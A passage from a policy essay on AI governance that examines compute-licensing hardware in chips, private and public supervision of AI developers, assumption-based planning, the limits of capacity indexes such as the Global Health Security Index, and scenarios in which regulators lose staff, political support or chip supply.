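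Meters and licences would go further. In one design, 10,000 tiny circuits spread across the chip would each hold a usage allowance, and the chip would stop working properly if nobody renewed the allowances. The circuits would add about 0.5 per cent to the number of transistors in an H100, so space on the chip is not the main obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If work began in January 2027, they would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then chip production may have spread to more countries, in which case a rule that bound a few companies would no longer cover most of the supply.

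A government would also have to make chipmakers include the devices, since few customers want to pay for a chip that someone else can limit. The United States could require the devices on exported chips. Whoever held the keys that renew the licences could then shut down data centres around the world. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political, because many countries would refuse to give Washington that power. Several governments could hold the keys jointly, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail, and one government might be able to block everyone else.

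Finally, someone has to check that owners have not tampered with the devices. Ansari argues that the devices don't have to be tamper-proof. To deter companies and criminals, cheating only has to cost more than complying. A foreign state could defeat the protection on a few chips but could hardly alter thousands one by one, and the protection is meant to leave traces of any attempt. Inspectors would have to check samples for those traces. They would also have to watch for a flaw that a foreign state had slipped in during design or manufacturing, since that could affect every chip in a production run.

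### The case for substitutes

Defenders of private supervision can accept most of these objections and still make a strong case that the alternative is a weak public office, and that private regulators can hire faster and pay far more. Clark and Hadfield observe that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the main American public funder of computer science had a budget of about $6 billion. They hope that people on AI companies' safety teams, whom the EU AI Office can't easily recruit, will leave to found regulatory start-ups, as engineers leave to found other businesses.

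Private regulators can also work across borders. One firm could hold licences in many countries and supervise a developer in all of them. Companies might also share data with it more readily than with a government. Countries that will never have a frontier testing office could rely on the checks that richer ones pay for. This is probably the best argument for regulatory markets, although Clark and Hadfield warn that there will be too little checking if every government leaves it to the others.

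Speed and pay help private auditors much less when developers have to be compelled to act. A skilled auditor can conclude that a model is dangerous, but a developer that disagrees can keep selling it until a court or an agency steps in. Substitutes therefore most help a government with a small expert office and strong legal powers, because the office can spend its time on the worst cases that auditors bring it. A government with neither would learn more about its problems but could do little about them. If a government is able but unwilling to act, private findings may still be useful, because a later government or a court could use them.

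The table shows how each substitute divides the work. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Substitute | Task it takes over | Task left to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Routine testing and supervision | Setting targets, judging the private regulators, making companies join |
| California's verifiers and registered auditors | Testing and reading, where a developer pays for it | Recognising competent auditors, removing bad ones, acting on findings |
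| A body like FINRA | Writing rules, testing models, routine discipline | Compulsory membership, approving rules, appeals, protection from spies |
| Embedded evaluators | Finding out what happens before release | A right of access, and an office that can act on a warning |
| White House Accord | Internal checks and outside audits the companies choose | Checking that they happen, and any penalty |
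| Liability | Deterring and compensating moderate harm | Courts that can get evidence and judge it; losses beyond a company's assets |
| Insurance | Pricing risk and inspecting clients | Making developers buy it; paying for catastrophes |
| Location checks | Confirming where chips are | Requiring the check, tracing chips that don't answer |
| Meters and licences in chips | Counting use and enforcing limits, if they work | Requiring them, holding the keys, inspecting for tampering |

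## Testing how much weight an assumption can bear

Using auditors, insurers or chip devices changes which public offices a plan depends on, but the plan still fails if one of those offices can't do its part. People writing a plan can look for these weak points in advance, and military planners have a method for doing so.

### Assumption-Based Planning

In the late 1980s, the US Army was planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends, and then the Soviet empire collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the alternative that the RAND Corporation developed for the Army. Planners start with an existing plan and list what would have to be true for it to work. They then pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

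An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. Some important assumptions don't meet this test. The Army expected to fight alongside allies and had spent a lot of money preparing to do so, but Dewar and colleagues did not count this as load-bearing, because the Army's operations would not change if it fought alone. They did count the belief that the Army's long-range weapons would be effective, since its whole concept of future warfare relied on them.

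An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. Planners have to set that period first, because almost any assumption can fail eventually.

Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find. Of the 23 assumptions the RAND team identified in the Army's concept, eight appeared nowhere in its documents. The team found them by taking statements about what the Army would do and asking what those statements implied about the world. The same approach works on a bill. If a bill requires an agency to evaluate every new model within 30 days, its drafters have assumed that the agency can hire evaluators, that developers will give them access in time, and that 30 days is long enough to reach a conclusion.

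For each load-bearing, vulnerable assumption, planners then prepare signposts, shaping actions and hedges. A signpost is an observable event that shows the assumption is starting to fail. A shaping action makes failure less likely, and a hedge prepares for it. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives the example of someone with an unreliable car who is planning a dinner date. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour in advance to borrow theirs is a hedge.

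The table applies the method to one assumption behind the EU's supervision of frontier developers. The answers are judgements.

| Step | Question | Answer for the EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | What has to be true? | The office can test every model above the systemic-risk threshold |
| Load-bearing? | Would the plan have to change a lot if this failed? | Yes, because orders and fines depend on what the tests find |
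| Vulnerable? | Could it plausibly fail within three years? | Yes, because the specialists can earn far more elsewhere |
| Signpost | What would give early warning? | A major model is still untested three months after release |
| Shaping action | What would make failure less likely? | Faster hiring and better pay |
| Hedge | What can the office prepare now? | Contracts with outside evaluators, signed before it needs them |

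It is also useful to ask whether each assumption in an AI governance plan concerns capacity, authority or political will. Contracts with evaluators help an office that is short of staff, but not one whose political leaders won't let it open a case.

Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost has to be unambiguous and that someone may try to falsify it. Headcount is therefore a poor signpost of an agency's expertise, because the agency can replace a departing chip specialist with a generalist and report no change. The time between a model's release and the first completed test is harder to fake.

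A signpost also has to appear early enough. If the assumption fails w months after the signpost appears, and the hedge takes h months to become usable, the hedge works only if

w ≥ h.

Suppose security clearances for outside evaluators take nine months, but an office can foresee a shortage of testers only six months ahead (both figures are illustrative). The office then has to start the clearances before it sees any sign of a shortage.

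There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method effective, and they judge theirs mainly by whether planners find it useful. But planners may find a method useful even if it misses the assumption that later ruins their plans. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed a booming economy. His team pointed this out, but the market fell before the company had properly considered a downturn.

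Officials may also prefer to leave an assumption unwritten. Few civil servants want to write that their plan depends on the minister staying interested. Chatham House recommends that everyone involved in AI policy label assumptions as assumptions, ask whose interests they serve, and war-game the worst outcomes. Asking whose interests they serve is useful here, because the assumption that a government can carry out a plan tends to suit the people who want the plan adopted.

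### Whether capacity can be measured

A reliable measure of state capacity would make it easier to judge whether an assumption is vulnerable. The best-known measure, the World Bank's Government Effectiveness indicator, combines surveys and expert ratings of public services, the civil service and policymaking. It covers nearly every country, but it mostly records opinions about a whole government, and raters may think well of a government partly because the country is rich. Its margins of error are also wide enough that small differences between countries mean little.

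In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), the political scientists Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman treat state capacity as something that can't be observed directly but can be estimated from many imperfect statistics. Their model combines 21 indicators of how well states tax, keep order and administer, and produces yearly scores for up to 177 countries between 1960 and 2015. The scores are valuable for studying how states develop over decades, but they can't show whether an export bureau recently lost its chip experts.

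AI readiness indexes are more recent. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, scores about 195 governments on roughly 40 indicators. It measures the conditions for using AI well in public services, and a government could meet all of them without having anyone who can test a frontier model. Chatham House would add the openness of institutions, press freedom, the rule of law and economic equality to such measures. These additions would measure a government's restraint more than its ability to supervise a developer.

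No AI emergency has yet shown whether the countries with high readiness scores cope better. Pandemic preparedness has had such a test.

### The country that came first

The Global Health Security Index, produced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and others, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It was published in late 2019, just before Covid. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

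Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared the index scores of 36 mostly rich countries with their rankings on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests as of 15 May 2020. The United States came 32nd, the United Kingdom came 35th, and the Netherlands, which was third in the index, came last.

This comparison was crude. It gave New Zealand a recovery rate of 124 per cent, and the United Kingdom and the Netherlands rates of under 1 per cent, presumably because these two countries reported hardly any recoveries. But the countries at the top of the index also did badly when ranked on deaths alone, with the United States 29th and the United Kingdom 33rd.

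Comparisons like this have two deeper problems. Rich countries have more old people, whom Covid was far more likely to kill, and capable governments count deaths more completely. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that data were more complete where governments were more effective. A government can therefore appear to have done worse because it recorded more of its deaths.

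Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. Instead of reported Covid deaths they used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. They then allowed for age by calculating

ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US Covid death rate at each age × people of that age).

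A country with a ratio of 2 had twice as many deaths as it would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate. Higher scores were correlated with slightly more deaths before the age adjustment (0.11, on a scale from −1 to 1) and with fewer deaths after it (−0.39).

This result is uncertain. It relied on one institute's estimates of excess deaths and disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Their main analysis also used the index's 2021 edition, which came out well into the pandemic and so can't count as a forecast. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, according to the GHS Index website.

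*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) had also adjusted for age and under-reporting, and found no meaningful relationship between preparedness scores and outcomes in 177 countries. It used models from the same institute, but measured infections and the share of infected people who died, and adjusted for more background conditions, such as body weight and air pollution. The disagreement therefore seems to come largely from choices about what to measure and what to adjust for.

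*The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviews 20 studies, with mixed results. Of the 12 that looked at deaths, seven found more deaths in high-scoring countries, three found fewer and three found no relationship. One study counts twice because the relationship reversed after 2021. Many of the unfavourable studies used reported deaths, so this tally probably makes the index look worse than it is.

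In the simple correlations that Ledesma and colleagues report, government effectiveness had a much stronger relationship with low excess mortality (−0.60) than the whole index did. Government effectiveness accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in excess mortality and the index for about 15 per cent, based on the squared correlations. The indicator for emergency response operations had almost no relationship with deaths (−0.03). Bollyky and colleagues found that infections were lower where people trusted the government and one another and where there was less corruption. None of this proves that effectiveness or trust saved lives, since countries that have them differ in many other ways.

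The safest lesson for AI is that a list of laws, plans and emergency centres is weak evidence of what a government will do under pressure. Prasiska and colleagues point out that the health index left out political leadership, and they partly blame America's high death toll on conflicting guidance from President Trump and public health experts. The problem with counting will also recur, because a country with a good AI supervisor will discover more incidents and may appear to have more dangerous AI than one that doesn't look for them.

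An evaluator would learn more about the office a plan relies on by testing it than by using a national score of government capacity, even if the test gave only a rough figure. Suppose the office checks AI models for flaws. The evaluator could give it 20 models, each with a hidden flaw, and count how many flaws it finds. If it finds 14, its success rate is 70 per cent, though with so few models the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent.

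### How quickly a chain of steps fails

Most plans work only if several steps succeed in a row. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this problem famous in *Implementation* (1973), a study of a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California. Almost everyone involved supported the programme, but after three years it had spent only a small part of its money and created few jobs.

As in the earlier example of fining a developer, the chances of independent steps multiply. If each of n steps works with probability p, the chance that all of them work is

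pⁿ.

If a plan depends on six independent steps and each has a 95 per cent chance of working, the chance that all six work is 74 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it falls to 26 per cent. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements that the Oakland programme needed. Even at 99 per cent each, the chance of getting all 70 would be about 49 per cent. *Can Implementation Work?*, a teaching page, quotes their conclusion that people should normally expect that "new programs will fail to get off the ground".

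By this arithmetic, hardly any federal programme should exist. Alexander's *Improbable Implementation* re-examines this paradox and notes that Elinor Bowen had already raised the model's estimated odds of success by dropping the assumption that the steps are independent. Officials can also retry a failed step. If each of the six steps has an 80 per cent chance of success, allowing one independent second attempt at each raises that chance to 96 per cent, and the chance that all six succeed rises from 26 to 78 per cent. Officials can also combine several approvals into one negotiation. Both tactics are less useful against a fast-moving danger, because a second attempt takes time.

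Independence is an especially poor assumption when one agency performs several steps. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency functions well three years out of four, and each step works 98 per cent of the time in those years. In the fourth year the agency functions badly, and each step works only 26 per cent of the time. Each step still works 80 per cent of the time on average over the four years. But all six steps work together about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent if they were independent, because most failures fall in the bad year.

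Bunching makes a chain of steps more reliable but backups less reliable. Two independent ways of catching a dangerous model, each 80 per cent reliable, would both miss it 4 per cent of the time. If the agency in the example ran both, that figure would rise to nearly 14 per cent. This suggests giving consecutive steps to one good agency and putting the backup elsewhere, under a different budget and leaders.

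### Whose capacity matters

When several governments share a task, the result may depend on the worst performer, the best performer or everyone's combined effort. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished these cases in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds a sea wall along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so the island's protection depends on that weakest link. If several missile-defence batteries fire at one incoming missile, only the best shot matters. In the ordinary case, which he called summation, every contribution adds to the total.

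Scott Barrett applied the same ideas to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, and the world had to wait for Somalia, which had the last natural case in 1977. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Climate change depends on total emissions.

If three governments have capacities of 2, 5 and 9 on some scale, a weakest-link task reaches level 2, a best-shot task level 9 and a summation task level 16. A donor with one unit of capacity to give should help the weakest government with a weakest-link task and the strongest with a best-shot task. For a summation task, it should help whichever government is cheapest to help. The following applications to AI are judgements, and most plans contain a mixture of these task types.

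Testing frontier models is close to a best-shot task, in which one capable government's work can serve the rest. If Britain's AI Security Institute discovers that a model can help someone make a pathogen and shares the result, other governments don't have to repeat the test. A country with no testing office can therefore still benefit, provided the testers have access to the model and are free to share what they find. As with private regulators, though, every government may leave the work to another. Stopping a training run, by contrast, depends on the state where the run takes place, even if other countries have good testers.

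Chip control depends on a few governments at the first sale. After that it becomes more like a weakest-link problem, since a smuggler can choose the country with the laxest customs service. But closing a large route helps even if a small one remains open, because the number of smuggled chips also matters. Even so, training customs analysts in a transit country may achieve more than adding the same number of agents in Washington.

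An international ban on dangerous AI is mostly a weakest-link problem among the countries with enough chips to break it. If 20 such countries each have an independent 95 per cent chance of enforcing the ban, the chance that all of them succeed is only 36 per cent. The drafters can change the number of such countries by setting a different chip limit. The 16-chip limit proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes almost every country a possible weak link. A limit of several thousand would leave far fewer, but would miss more small projects.

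In benefit sharing, collecting money and paying it out depend on individual countries in different ways. Collecting was a weakest-link problem when companies could report their profits wherever taxes were lowest. The global minimum tax partly changed that, though less so for American multinationals. Paying is a summation task, so if one country's payment system fails, its own people suffer but people in other countries still get their money.

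### Institutions that get their tasks too early

*Capability Traps?*, by the development economists Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, argues that giving a weak government new duties in the hope that it grows into them can make things worse. In what they call premature load bearing, unrealistic expectations put so much stress on an administration that its capability weakens or even collapses. *Looking Like a State* (2012), by the same three economists, adds that such demands cut off local learning and deprive reforms of support from key political groups.

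In isomorphic mimicry, a government copies the outward form of a successful institution without acquiring its function. After violence in the Solomon Islands in the early 2000s, a foreign assistance mission paid for a modern courthouse and jail. The court sat twice in the building's first year, while some 800 cases waited. A government under pressure to join an AI treaty could similarly open an AI safety institute with a website and a director but no access to any AI model.

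Overload can make itself worse by driving out staff. Suppose an office has 40 specialists who can each handle five files a year, or 200 in total, but 260 files arrive every year. Each year, a tenth of the staff leave because of the overload, and the office can't replace them.

| Year | Specialists | Files completed | Backlog at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 200 | 60 |
| 2 | 36 | 180 | 140 |
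| 3 | About 32 | 162 | 238 |

After three years, the backlog is well over a year's work for the remaining staff. The office could have handled 200 files a year indefinitely if the law had required no more than that. All these figures are illustrative.

The remedy is to phase duties in, for example by starting with incident reports, adding tests once officials can read the reports well, and imposing fines after that. Phasing is risky because developers won't wait for the schedule, and a model may become dangerous while the office is still learning to read reports. An office with too little to do also learns little. The office therefore has to take on some of the work early, and a legislature can make this safer by letting the office choose its most urgent cases instead of requiring it to handle every one.

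Phasing also won't necessarily produce quick results in the weakest states. The 15 least capable governments in 2008 would need an average of roughly 670 years to reach Singapore's level at their pace since independence. This isn't a forecast, but it suggests that a plan for the next decade shouldn't depend on most of them catching up.

### If an agency loses a third of its experts

Three scenarios show what happens to the four kinds of plan when an assumption about the state fails. The table entries are judgements informed by the episodes described earlier, not results from a test of the plans.

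In the first scenario, an agency loses a third of its experts within a year but keeps its legal powers and its leaders' support. This is a little worse than the recent losses at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. The EU's safety unit would fall from 40 people to about 27. If each of 18 models takes one full-time tester, as assumed earlier, the unit could still test every model, but only nine people would remain for enforcement, and a single contested case takes ten.

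| Plan | First assumption to fail | Signpost | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation of developers | The office can test models and pursue a breach at the same time | Tests continue, but no new cases open | Outside evaluators under contract; staff on loan from another regulator |
| Chip control | Analysts can recognise a suspicious order | Inspectors make as many visits but find fewer diversions | Former specialists on call, with clearances kept up to date |
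| International agreement | Officials can tell a breach from a bookkeeping error | Discrepancies stay unexplained for longer | A technical team that several countries share |
| Benefit sharing | Auditors can challenge a company's profit figures | Final tax bills increasingly match what companies declare | A simpler tax to fall back on, such as VAT |

The damage to the international agreement may be less visible than the damage to the others. In the earlier example of an intelligence service judging a rival's projects, about 30 per cent of its alarms were right. If inexperienced analysts wrongly flagged 20 per cent of harmless projects instead of 10 per cent, only about 17 per cent of alarms would be right. A government might then start falsely accusing others of breaches, and those governments would learn to ignore its accusations.

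Benefit-sharing payments would continue for a while, because they rely more on registers and computers than on rare experts. But the loss would reduce revenue. If assessment fell from 80 to 60 per cent in the earlier leakage example, the amount reaching people would fall from about $55 billion to $41 billion.

The damage also depends on which third of the staff leaves. An agency that can quickly identify its ten most important people and offer them a reason to stay may lose less than a third of its ability.

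### If leaders withdraw their support

In the second scenario the experts stay and the laws remain in force, but the people in charge no longer want to use them. From outside this can look like a staff shortage, since little gets done in either case. But a short-staffed agency usually slows down everywhere, while one without political support may handle routine files on time and stall only when a case involves a powerful company. The long gap in additions to America's export blacklist fits a lack of political support better than a staff shortage, because investigations continued.

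| Plan | First assumption to fail | Signpost | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation of developers | Leaders will let the office act on a bad test result | The office keeps testing but stops publishing | A legal duty to publish; courts that injured people can use |
| Chip control | Leaders will act against important companies | Investigations open at the usual rate, but listings stop | A deadline to decide, or to explain the delay to the legislature |
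| International agreement | The host government will act on what inspectors find | Inspectors wait longer for visas and documents | Other countries' own monitoring; a long notice period for leaving |
| Benefit sharing | Legislators will keep paying the money out | A budget diverts part of it "for one year" | A separate fund that pays by formula |

These hedges all move some power away from the leaders who have lost interest, but none is certain to work. Alaska has a formula for its oil dividend, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A deadline can also produce a hurried refusal instead of a proper decision. Still, the hedges make inaction visible, and a leader who has to sign a refusal may prefer to act.

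More staff or a backup office under the same minister would be a poor hedge here. In the United States, the state attorneys general are a better backup because the president can't dismiss them, but they have few people who can test a model.

Safeguards against leaders who won't act can make it harder to restrain leaders who act too readily. An automatic penalty, for example, would prevent an official from excusing a harmless breach. A duty to publish and explain is less risky because leaders must justify their decision but are still free to make it.

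### If a state central to chip supply falls into disorder

The third scenario concerns a state that is hard to replace in the chip supply chain. Taiwan, home of TSMC, is the clearest case. An invasion, a blockade or a domestic political collapse could interrupt the government's control of its territory. The consequences depend on whether the factories keep running.

If they stop, the chips already in data centres and warehouses become more valuable. Stolen chips also no longer become outdated, because no better ones appear. Guards and customs officers would then have to protect the existing stock for longer, against thieves with more to gain.

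If the factories keep running but nobody supervises sales, chips may go to whoever pays most. Production probably couldn't continue for long, because the factories need foreign parts, chemicals and servicing, which other governments could withhold. The engineers' knowledge would last longer than the machines. A fund to employ the engineers elsewhere, as the Nunn–Lugar programme did for Soviet weapons scientists, would be much more useful if other governments had agreed on it beforehand.

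| Plan | First assumption to fail | Signpost | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation of developers | Compute thresholds catch the most dangerous models | Models below the threshold match the dangerous abilities of those above it | Power to regulate a model because of its test results |
| Chip control | Makers' records show where new chips went | Serial numbers turn up that match no recorded sale | Copies of the records abroad; money ready for guards and engineers |
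| International agreement | Declared stocks include nearly all chips | More chips stop answering location checks | Location checks in chips before the crisis; rules for an emergency recount |
| Benefit sharing | AI profits keep coming in | Developers postpone data centres, and revenue falls below payments | A reserve outside the AI industry |

A shortage would affect the regulation of developers less directly. It might slow training and give supervisors time to catch up. But it would also push developers to get more out of the chips they have, so dangerous models might fall below the legal thresholds sooner. Governments that fear losing their supply might also relax safety rules to keep their own developers ahead, and political will would then fail soon after the thresholds did.

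Chip controls would be hardest to maintain if the United States itself fell into disorder. To take over the controls, the Taiwanese and Dutch governments would need their own licensing staff, information about buyers and agreement on whom to refuse. They could start preparing by keeping copies of the relevant records and practising joint decisions. The US government may not welcome this, because a partner that can run the controls without it could also relax them.

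For benefit sharing, the main hedge is a financial reserve. A fund that pays out $55 billion a year and loses half its income would need a reserve of $55 billion to keep paying in full for two years. If the reserve consisted of shares in AI companies, it would lose much of its value in the same crisis that cut the fund's income, so the fund would have to hold safer assets and give up some of the industry's gains in good years.
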